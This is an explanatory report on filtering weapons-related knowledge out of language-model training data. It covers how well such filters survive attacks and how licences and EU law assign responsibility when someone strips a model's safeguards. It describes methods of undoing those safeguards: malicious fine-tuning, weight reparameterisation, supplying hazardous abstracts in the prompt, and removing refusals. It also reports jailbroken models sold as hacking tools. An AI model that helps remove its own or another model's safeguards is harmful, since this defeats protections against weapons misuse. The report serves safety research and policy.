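The most detailed public account of a filter for weapons-related knowledge comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, a study by the research group EleutherAI, UK AISI and Oxford University. Their pipeline works roughly as follows:

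1. **Define the hazard.** The researchers used the six topics of the WMDP biology test, such as dual-use virology, and a collection of 24,453 documents on them. This material is fairly harmless in itself but close to knowledge that could help someone make a weapon.
2. **Flag documents by terms.** A language model drew up a list of key terms from the collection. Any training document with at least two of them went on to the next step. About 92% of documents had fewer and stayed in the training data.
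3. **Score the flagged documents.** A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled examples, estimated how likely each flagged document was to contain the hazard. The word "pathogen" can appear in a paper on modifying viruses or a leaflet on washing hands, and the classifier can use the context to tell them apart.
4. **Drop documents above a cutoff.** A lower cutoff catches more dangerous material but also removes more ordinary biology.
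5. **Train the model on the rest.** The researchers repeated a little of the remaining data so that the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same amount of text.
6. **Measure the hazard and general ability.** They compared each filtered model with a twin that they had trained in the same way on unfiltered data.

Searching for terms takes little computing power and leaves only about one document in twelve for the classifier to check. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as training the model did.

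In their stricter version, the researchers skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document. This reduced the chance of missing dangerous material but also removed a lot of harmless science.

Removing individual tokens instead of whole documents can reduce that waste. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove a model's knowledge of medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while preserving its knowledge of biology. Filtering tokens reduced the model's medical ability as much as dropping whole documents did, with less damage to its knowledge of biology.

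### What developers disclose

For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused the filters it had built for GPT-4o to remove chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content from the training data. Wallace and colleagues add that OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half. This account is more specific than most developers' statements, but it doesn't include how much text the filters removed. Casper and colleagues find that model cards often omit such figures, which makes it hard to compare different companies' filters.

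It is less clear whether Meta filters its training data. In its report on the first Muse Spark, Meta names several protections against chemical and biological misuse but does not "outline the full set of deployed mitigations", so it may have filtered the data without saying so. If it did, plenty of knowledge remained, since Muse Spark answered 88.4% of the WMDP biology questions correctly. The question matters more now that people can download a related model, Muse Spark Open.

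Google's accounts of its filtering for Gemma don't make clear whether it removed weapons knowledge. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers another open-weight model, is more explicit about what was removed. It describes filtering out sexual content and personal data, and leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" for the future.

It is unclear whether Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek filters weapons knowledge out of its training data, or whether Amazon did so for Ergo, which it released in December 2026. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B did well on biology in Meta's comparison, and DeepSeek's R1-0528 did well on OpenAI's questions about biological threats. If either company filtered out this material, its model still learned much of what those tests cover.

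Different kinds of filtering have different benefits. Removing personal data makes a model less likely to reveal someone's address, and removing child sexual abuse material serves another purpose, but neither stops a model from learning virology. Filtering out toxic text may not prevent toxic behaviour for long. O'Brien and colleagues attacked models that another team had trained on data filtered for harmful content, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. The researchers suspect that a model needs little precise knowledge to be insulting or to attempt a harmful request, whereas scientific facts come from a small set of documents that a developer can remove.

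The use of filtering to remove weapons knowledge from training data may be growing, but the public record doesn't show it. Researchers often describe filtering as common. Rathi and Radford wrote in January 2026 that most frontier companies use some basic form of it. That October, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, by Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, called it one of the most common safeguards for open-weight language models. But both papers support these claims with a handful of documents that cover several kinds of harmful content, and neither counts the developers that filter for weapons knowledge.

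### What the Deep Ignorance experiments found

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Someone who always chose the longest answer would score 46% on the original WMDP biology test, so to measure the models' knowledge more accurately, they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also prepared a harder version in which the model had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others.

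The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. On the multiple-choice version, they did worse than the unfiltered model but better than models protected by circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's internal processing of harmful subjects. Filtering did not visibly lower scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the documents they had used to define the hazard. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with only post-training defences.

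Fine-tuning the models on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the knowledge that filtering had kept out. Filtering's durability is an advantage for honest businesses that adapt a model.

The researchers also tried rewriting the dangerous documents to include false information and adding them to the training data, hoping to make the subject harder to learn later. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and sometimes the model did better on the biology questions afterwards. The false documents may have made the model familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

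These were weak models by current standards. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered version reached about 50% on the original WMDP biology test, far below the scores of small models from 2026 such as Muse Glimmer. They also did not train their models to chat or use tools. A more capable model might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology, which Casper and colleagues list as an open question.

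### What happens with larger models

Later experiments suggest that filtering removes more ability as models grow. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, filtering out individual tokens left a model that predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering out whole documents had a much smaller effect, leaving a model that matched an unfiltered one trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power.

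*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trend in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As models grew, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened on the removed subjects and stayed small on others. The largest language models in any of these experiments were the 6.9-billion-parameter ones in *Deep Ignorance*, so applying the results to a model with hundreds of billions of parameters requires a large extrapolation.

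A wider gap also doesn't mean the filter is harder to undo. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) again used medicine as a stand-in and measured how much medical text an attacker needed to make a filtered model predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. The table gives the results in millions of tokens.

| Model size (parameters) | Document filtering | Document filtering, then unlearning | Token filtering | Document filtering with suppression |
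|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

Suppression, the method that Glarou and Jaggi propose, became more durable as the models grew, while document filtering did not. Every 50 training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had filtered out. At the largest size, an attacker needed about 20 times as much text to undo filtering and suppression together as to undo filtering alone. Suppression also did some damage to the model's knowledge of biology and its general knowledge, though much less than to its knowledge of medicine.

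Even the best result in the table is a tiny fraction of the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. The studies used different subjects, model sizes and measures, so the figures aren't directly comparable. A model may also get better at predicting medical papers partly by learning their style, before it learns much medicine. After a longer attack, the model trained with suppression still scored lower on medical questions than the one with document filtering alone, but it no longer scored lower than the token-filtered model.

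Some researchers have worried that a model can't learn to refuse requests about a danger if its training data left that danger out. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. Their best token-filtered model refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and was not noticeably more likely to refuse ordinary ones. The document-filtered model had trouble distinguishing the two kinds of question. A developer could therefore combine refusal training with token filtering.

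### A challenge to the original result

The strongest criticism of *Deep Ignorance* uses that paper's own models. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same model can take different numerical forms, which give the same answers but may learn at different speeds when someone fine-tunes them.

Rosati and colleagues changed the form of the filtered model's weights and then trained it on biology questions. After 293 steps, it answered 69.3% of the training questions correctly, almost the same as the unfiltered model's 68.9%. Without the change, it reached only 58.5%. They could also slow the unfiltered model's learning without removing any of its knowledge. They conclude that filtering during pretraining "may have little to no tamper-resistance effect" once developers account for the form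 of the weights.

This result is good evidence that slow retraining alone doesn't prove a model lacks the knowledge, but weaker evidence that filtering accomplishes nothing. The test was short compared with the 10,000 steps in the original study, and a model can memorise answers to its training questions without learning the subject. On questions it had not trained on, the altered filtered model scored 54.0%, compared with 60.0% for the unfiltered one, though that difference is uncertain with only three runs of each. A longer test on unseen questions would help settle the dispute. Until then, a developer that wants to claim its filter is durable should let outsiders try attacks of this kind.

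### Retraining on the missing material

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much. Someone who can fine-tune a model for 100 steps probably has the equipment and skill to continue for thousands more. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a single run of the attack in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 in rented computing. Fine-tuning a model ten times as large on the same amount of text would cost roughly ten times as much, which is still cheap, although a larger model might need more or less text.

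The main reply is that good documents are harder to get than computing power. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. The $200,000 includes writing the test questions, which an attacker wouldn't need. But dangerous material should be harder to assemble than a harmless substitute like WMDP, so the obstacle may be substantial.

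It is much smaller where the missing data is already in a public database. Maiwald and colleagues showed this with protein models, which learn patterns in protein sequences and which biologists use to predict the effects of mutations. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of viral mutations, but 99% as much for other proteins. The filter therefore worked selectively, although most of the loss came from one family of viruses.

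The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing sequences and recovered almost all the lost ability. For the largest model, the fine-tuning cost between $47 and $79 in computing and slightly reduced performance on other proteins. The cost rose with model size, but a laboratory or a determined individual could still easily afford it.

Filtering the training data delays misuse most when the missing knowledge is scattered, hard to recognise or unpublished. It protects much less against someone who has the right material in a well-organised file.

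### Looking the material up

A model trained without dangerous knowledge can still use that knowledge if it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Adding circuit breaking made them worse at using it, which suggests that the two defences work better together. However, the researchers got past every defence they tested by combining fine-tuning with the abstracts.

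The researchers reply that if a search tool can find the dangerous passage, a person could use the same tool without the model. That is fair when the answer is in one clear paragraph, but less convincing when the model can read dozens of papers, explain the terms and apply the findings to a particular problem. In OpenAI's tests, browsing also improved the altered gpt-oss model's score for practical know-how.

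Some laboratory knowledge isn't online, so a search tool can't supply it. Filtering adds little to this protection, though, because knowledge that nobody has written down was never in the training data.

The ability to look things up can be an advantage in a hosted model, because the provider could train one filtered model and give only approved researchers access to a database of sensitive papers. A developer that publishes the weights cannot control what people connect to the model.

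### Hacking and ordinary coding

Filtering is hardest to apply when a dangerous skill is also useful. A good programming assistant has to understand how software fails, read unfamiliar code and run tools from a command line. Attackers and network defenders need these same skills. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit the harmful uses without damaging the useful ones.

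Amazon (2026) says in *Introducing Amazon Ergo* that Ergo ranks first among American open-weight models on all seven coding tests the company reports. If Amazon left enough knowledge of code out of the training data to make Ergo useless for hacking, programmers would have little reason to choose it.

Removing only texts about security would have fewer drawbacks but might not help much. The altered gpt-oss failed OpenAI's hacking tests mostly because of general clumsiness, which training on ordinary coding tasks could reduce.

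Roland and colleagues did include cybersecurity in an experiment with 800-million-parameter models, alongside virology, nuclear physics and a less common programming language. Their method stores knowledge of each subject in a separate part of the model, which the developer can delete. Deleting a part gave results close to those of filtering the training data. It also withstood a small fine-tuning attack better than unlearning did, though the researchers expect a larger attack to recover some of the ability. A company could offer the full model to vetted security teams and publish a version without the cybersecurity part.

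This would be a useful compromise if it worked for real hacking skills, but the experiment measured how well the models predicted cybersecurity papers, not whether they could break into systems. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a related method that handles mislabelled documents better and achieves a better balance than filtering, though it uses more computing. Its tests used two languages and biology articles from Wikipedia, which are much easier to separate than attack and defence in the same piece of code.

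### What gpt-oss can show about its filter

Wallace and colleagues tried to measure the effect of removing biology data from gpt-oss by comparing it with o4-mini, which has similar general ability. OpenAI had halved some biology datasets for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, so the researchers expected o4-mini to do better on biology. After removing the refusals from both models, they found similar scores and concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

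The comparison suggests that halving some of the biology data had little effect. It is weaker evidence about the filters from GPT-4o, because OpenAI may have used them for o4-mini too. The models also differ in other ways that could have hidden an effect. For example, if OpenAI's training methods made gpt-oss unusually good at biology for its size, the two models could have performed equally well even if the filter removed a good deal of knowledge.

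Wallace and colleagues suggest, more hopefully, that attackers may gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology. But that could be because the model already knows most of what the extra documents would teach it. With its refusals removed, gpt-oss easily beat the expert baseline on OpenAI's questions about biological threats. It clearly retained a lot of relevant knowledge, but nobody can tell how much more it would have had without the filter unless it is compared with an unfiltered version.

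The *Deep Ignorance* results don't contradict this. O'Brien and colleagues removed every document with two flagged terms, while OpenAI kept about half of several biology datasets. A model may need to see a fact only a few times to learn it, so removing half the documents could leave nearly all the facts.

To measure the effect of its filter properly, OpenAI would need an unfiltered version of the model, trained in the same way on the same data plus the hazardous documents. It has not released one. OpenAI says that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, and that the smaller gpt-oss-20b needed almost ten times fewer. At the $4 per chip-hour that Maiwald and colleagues use, training an unfiltered version would cost about $8.4 million for the larger model and a little under $1 million for the smaller. OpenAI could keep the unfiltered version private and publish only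 the difference between the two versions' scores, before and after malicious fine-tuning. Testing the same filter on much smaller models would be cheaper, but the results might not apply to the full-sized ones.

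## Who is responsible for an altered model

Meta forbids users of Llama 4 to remove its safeguards and can end the licence of anyone who does. Google, OpenAI and several other developers have released models under standard open-source licences that let people change them however they like. A ban like Meta's has limited effect because a developer can rarely find out who altered a model, and the altered copy keeps working after the licence ends. EU rules can make someone who alters a model responsible for it as its provider, but the main test is how much computing power the change took, and removing safeguards takes very little.

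### Acting, agreeing and being liable

Suppose a hobbyist removes Llama's refusals and posts the altered model online. A company builds a chatbot on it, and a customer uses the chatbot to defraud a pensioner. This case involves three kinds of responsibility.

Practical responsibility lies with whoever can still prevent the harm. A company that runs the altered model for customers can filter their requests or close their accounts, and the site that hosts the model can take it down. Meta could no longer prevent the harm after it published the weights.

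Contractual responsibility depends on who agreed to which terms. According to Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025), anyone who uses or distributes the model accepts the license's terms, so they bind both the hobbyist and the company, but not the pensioner, who never agreed to them.

Courts decide legal liability, under criminal law or the rules on negligence and defective products. A licence can settle whether Meta or a company using its model pays, but it can't take away a harmed person's right to sue either of them.

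Meta's Llama 4 licence makes users "solely responsible" for deciding whether their use is appropriate and has them "assume any risks". This protects Meta against complaints from its own users. Meta also relies on an indemnity, in which the user promises to cover Meta if a third party sues over the user's use or distribution of the model. The indemnity is valuable only if Meta can identify the user and the user can pay, so it is nearly worthless when the user is an anonymous hobbyist.

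### What the licences allow

The table compares the terms for particular models. Developers may change their terms between releases, so deployers should check the licence for the exact version they use.

| Model | Licence | Removing safeguards | What the developer can do about misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 (April 2025) | Meta's own, with a use policy | Forbidden | End the licence, require deletion, claim under the indemnity |
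| Gemma 1 to 3 (2024–25) | Google's own, with a use policy | Forbidden if the aim is a prohibited use | End the agreement or restrict use |
| Gemma 4 (April 2026) | Apache 2.0 | Not mentioned, so allowed | Nothing under the licence |
| gpt-oss (August 2025) | Apache 2.0, with a short usage policy | Not mentioned, so allowed | No stated remedy |
| Muse Glimmer (August 2026) | Apache 2.0 | Not mentioned, so allowed | Nothing under the licence |
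| Muse Spark Open (October 2026) | Muse Model License, with a use policy | Not covered in Meta's announcement | Not covered in Meta's announcement |
| Mistral Large 3 (December 2025) | Apache 2.0 | Not mentioned, so allowed | Nothing under the licence |
| Qwen3 (April 2025) | Apache 2.0 | Not mentioned, so allowed | Nothing under the licence |
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | MIT | Not mentioned, so allowed | Nothing under the licence |
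| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | MIT, with an added branding rule | Not mentioned, so allowed | Enforce the branding rule |

Meta added its ban on removing safeguards in 2024. The *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits malware, weapons development, fraud and much else, but doesn't mention safeguards. The ban appears in the *Use Policy* for Llama 3.2, released that September, and in the policy for Llama 4. It also applies to anyone who helps others remove safeguards, which would include someone who had accepted the licence and made a removal tool.

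The ban also applies to people who mean no harm. Dombrowski and colleagues removed the refusals from two Llama 3.2 models to measure how dangerous they became. The policy's literal wording prohibits this without Meta's permission, and Meta's Llama 4 policy has no exception for research. A poison-control service that trained Llama to discuss lethal doses could also violate the ban. A business that weakens the refusals by accident is less likely to violate it, because the ban covers only intentional removal.

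Under Meta's licence, anyone who fine-tunes Llama 4 and distributes the result must put "Llama" at the start of its name. A person who removes the safeguards and follows this rule therefore puts Meta's brand on a model that breaks Meta's policy. The licence also makes users the owners of their modifications, which is consistent with Meta's view that the person who changes a model should be responsible for the change.

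Google has moved in the opposite direction from Meta. In April 2026 Google DeepMind announced that Gemma 4 would use Apache 2.0 instead of Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*. Those terms still apply to earlier Gemma models, including altered versions and versions that people reach through a hosting service. As first published in 2024, they came with a policy against circumventing safety filters for prohibited purposes. Google also reserved the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", although it has no technical means of restricting a copy on someone else's computer.

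Apache 2.0 lets people use, change and redistribute a model for any purpose. They must pass on the licence and mark the files they changed, and they lose their patent rights under the licence if they sue over patents in the model. The developer gives no warranty and disclaims most liability. The MIT licence, which DeepSeek used for R1, is shorter and requires little more than keeping the copyright notice. DeepSeek had barred military use in the licence for its first V3 model, released in December 2024, but dropped such limits for R1 a month later.

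OpenAI's usage policy for gpt-oss is only a few lines long and requires users to obey the law. This is consistent with OpenAI's approach to testing, since a company that expects attackers to retrain its model has little reason to rely on a rule against it. Moonshot added a term to the MIT licence for Kimi K2 that requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name.

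Meta uses both approaches. It released the small Glimmer under Apache 2.0 but wrote a new licence for the much stronger Muse Spark Open, with what Meta calls "limited commercial terms". According to Lambert's summary, products must display "Built with Muse", companies that earn more than $20 million a month across their whole business need a separate licence to deploy the model, and users must accept a use policy. These terms also cover altered versions and the model's outputs, so a company that trains another model on text from Muse Spark Open can't be sure what its legal obligations are.

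Neither Meta's announcement nor Lambert's summary says whether the use policy forbids removing safeguards. If the policy follows Llama 4's, Meta bans removing safeguards from a model it encourages customers to retrain, and those customers would need to know how much weakening counts as removal.

### What ending a licence achieves

If someone breaks the Llama 4 terms, Meta may end the agreement, and the person must then delete the model and stop using it. To make that happen, Meta would have to:

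1. learn that someone had altered or misused the model;
2. find out who it was;
3. show that the person had accepted the licence and broken it;
4. persuade the person to delete every copy, or sue in California, whose courts have exclusive jurisdiction under the agreement.

The first two steps are often impossible if someone runs the altered copy at home, and even with a court order, Meta would not know whether a copy remains on another drive.

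Meta could also ask a hosting site to take down an altered model without filing a lawsuit or identifying the person who uploaded it. But such requests usually rely on copyright, and courts have not settled whether copyright protects a model's weights. A site may remove the model anyway, under its own rules or to avoid a dispute.

If a model is released under Apache 2.0 or MIT, an altered copy doesn't breach the licence unless the uploader left out the required notices. Otherwise, a developer that wants a site to remove the copy can only appeal to the site's own rules. This is a drawback of permissive licences, though a small one as long as developers seldom make such requests.

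### The Chinese military's use of Llama

In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had used Llama to develop AI tools. In the best-known example, they fine-tuned an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model on military dialogues to make ChatBIT. They wanted to make the model good at military work rather than to remove its refusals, but the licence problem is the same, because they altered a downloaded model for a purpose that Meta prohibits.

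Meta's public policy director, Molly Montgomery, told Reuters that any use of Llama by the People's Liberation Army was "unauthorised and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Meta also argued that one outdated American model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI. A few days later, Meta announced that it would allow the US military to use Llama.

Transformer's *Meta’s AI ‘safeguards’ are an elaborate fiction*, an article from that month, calls both the reply and the announcement meaningless because Meta cannot stop anyone from using weights it has published. The article accepts that the benefits of open release might outweigh the drawbacks, and mainly objects to Meta presenting its policies as a form of control.

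Montgomery's reply was accurate about the contract. Meta's policies bar military use, and nothing suggests that the Chinese researchers had permission. But Montgomery did not address what Meta could do. Meta could end a licence that the researchers had already ignored, or sue them in an American court whose judgment a Chinese military institute could disregard, and neither step would remove ChatBIT from their computers.

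*Transformer* is less convincing about the American announcement. A US defence contractor has lawyers and government customers and would probably not build a product on a model whose terms prohibit military work, so Meta's permission made a difference to it. The policy for Llama 4, published five months later, still bars military use in general, so the permission seems to be an exception for particular users. Such a ban can therefore restrain an American company but have no effect on a foreign army.

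Meta's second argument, about China's spending, concerns how much harm the release did. It may well be right, since a 13-billion-parameter model from 2023 was weak even by 2024 standards. But the argument is unrelated to the use policy, and it would be much harder to make about Muse Spark Open.

### Should the deployer answer for the harm?

The case for holding deployers responsible starts from Meta's point that deployers know their users and what the model is connected to. A deployer that altered the model also knows of a danger the original developer may never learn about. The Llama 4 policy requires deployers to tell their users about any known dangers of their systems, which would include missing refusals.

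Holding the original developer liable for every later change would often be unfair. A university that published a small, harmless model could be sued because a stranger trained the model on specialist material years later. That risk might lead small developers to stop publishing models, while the largest companies could afford the lawyers and continue.

The objection is that people who strip safeguards on purpose are the least likely to obey the licence terms, since someone willing to commit fraud will also be willing to break a licence. *Transformer* cites research from Indiana University which found that criminals sell AI hacking tools on the dark web, many powered by jailbroken versions of Llama 2. It also reports that CrowdStrike, a security company, suspected an attacker of using Llama 2 against a North American financial firm in 2023. In cases like these, the user is morally and legally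 responsible, but holding them responsible prevents harm only if the police can find them.

Transformer points to an example of the same problem in Meta's own research. Meta found that Llama 3 complied with clearly malicious prompts up to 26% of the time in one test, and wrote that it expected deployers to add guardrails "as a best practice in all deployments". Deployers who write the malicious prompts themselves can't be expected to do this.

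The two sides are partly answering different questions. Deployers should be responsible for how they run a model, and the developer for the decision to publish it. If the developer can foresee that people will remove the safeguards, a clause that passes the risk to users doesn't make the release safer.

A licence's ban on misuse helps a company deal with customers and gives hosting sites a reason to act. But the company should give it very little weight when assessing how much a release could help someone make a weapon.

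### Has any developer enforced its terms?

In 2024 *Transformer* asked Meta how it enforces the Llama terms and how often. Meta did not reply, and the reporter "could not find any public cases of Meta enforcing its policies". That finding covers only Meta, up to November 2024, and does not rule out private enforcement, such as a warning letter or a request to a hosting site.

After someone leaked the weights of the first LLaMA model in March 2023, Meta sent GitHub, a site for sharing software, a copyright notice against a program that downloaded them. GitHub took the program down, but copies of the weights continued to circulate. Meta was willing to use a takedown request to control distribution, but this one was a response to copying rather than the removal of safeguards.

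Enforcement seems rare, if it happens at all, given how many altered models are in circulation. People have made thousands with one removal tool alone, although some of those came from models whose licences allow this. Altered Llama models are easy to recognise when their makers follow Meta's naming rule, and Meta's policies give an email address for reporting violations.

Lambert expects little change with Muse Spark Open. He describes its licence as "complex and unproven in court", predicts that many users will ignore it, and thinks Meta will probably pursue only egregious violations. He writes that almost nobody complied with earlier rules requiring products to display a model's name, although anyone who looks at the product can see a breach. Compliance is unlikely to be better with a ban on altering private copies, which nobody can see.

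Hosting companies are better placed to act because they can refuse to carry an altered version. Meta lists seven services that run Muse Spark Open for customers and four that offer the weights for download, including Hugging Face and services run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If the main hosts published how many requests they receive to remove altered models, who sent them and what happened next, outsiders could see whether developers use the powers they reserve.

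### When EU law treats the modifier as the provider

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the European market. Providers must document the model, publish a summary of the training content and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of models that could pose "systemic risk" have further duties, such as testing the model, reducing the risk and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model could pose this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

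A person who modifies someone else's model can become a provider too. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission set an indicative threshold, which is that the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original model:

computing used for the modification > ⅓ × computing used to train the original

If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's figure, the Commission substitutes a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original is a systemic-risk model, or a third of 10²³ if it is another general-purpose model. The guidelines do not bind courts.

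Removing safeguards takes far less computing than the threshold for becoming a provider. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on 550 billion tokens, and their longest attack on the filtered versions used about 300 million. To become a provider, a modifier would have to train one of these models on more than 183 billion tokens, about 600 times as many as the attack used. Editing the weights to suppress refusals takes even less computing than that attack.

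Training gpt-oss-120b, a larger model, took 2.1 million chip-hours, so the threshold would be about 700,000 chip-hours, or $2.8 million at $4 an hour. An attacker who spent $1 million on computing, the minimum budget OpenAI had in mind for its malicious fine-tuning test, would get 250,000 chip-hours and also stay well below the threshold.

Even a major developer's fine-tuning can fall below the threshold. DeepSeek fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on 800,000 examples and published the resulting model. Meta had trained the original model on about 15 trillion tokens, so DeepSeek's examples would have had to average millions of tokens each to reach a third of that.

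The Commission uses the amount of computing power a change takes to judge whether it is large enough to affect a model's abilities or risks. This is a sensible measure for a company that continues training a model to make it more capable, and it spares thousands of small businesses from a provider's duties when they adapt a model. It works badly for safeguards, because a change that takes little computing power can make a model much more dangerous.

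Even if a change falls below the threshold, a business that puts the altered model into a product may be responsible for the finished AI system under other parts of the Act, and criminal law applies to anyone who uses the model to commit a crime. If the change passes the threshold, the modifier's duties for an ordinary general-purpose model cover only the modification. For example, the modifier would have to document its changes and its own training data, but not the original model. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the modifier also takes on the duties that apply to such models.

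The original developer remains the provider of the model it released. The Act exempts free and open-source models from some of the paperwork, but not if they pose systemic risk, which Constantin notes excludes frontier models. The Commission also does not count a licence as free and open-source if large users need separate permission. Llama 4's limit of 700 million monthly users would therefore rule out the exemption, and Muse Spark Open's revenue limit very likely would too.

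The EU's voluntary code of practice asks developers of systemic-risk models to make their safeguards robust against attacks, including fine-tuning, taking account of how they release the model. This addresses safeguard removal more directly than the computing threshold does, because it asks the developer to act before release. Google, OpenAI and Mistral signed the code in 2025. Meta declined, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does.

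A developer can also try to keep its model out of the EU. In the Llama 4 policy, Meta withholds the licence for multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people who live in the EU and companies based there. People in the EU may still use products that contain those models. If a developer has clearly excluded the EU and another company builds the model into a product for the EU market, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider, however little it changed the model. The exclusion can therefore move the provider's legal duties to that company, which Meta's disclaimers cannot do.

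Compensation for victims falls under a separate law, the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products, including software, that reach the market after December 9, 2026. A person who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, can be liable as its manufacturer. Whether a change is substantial can depend on how much it adds to the risk, so removing a model's refusals could count even though it takes little computing. The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software that people supply outside a business, which probably exempts a hobbyist who posts an altered model for free. A company that sells a chatbot built on that model would not be exempt.
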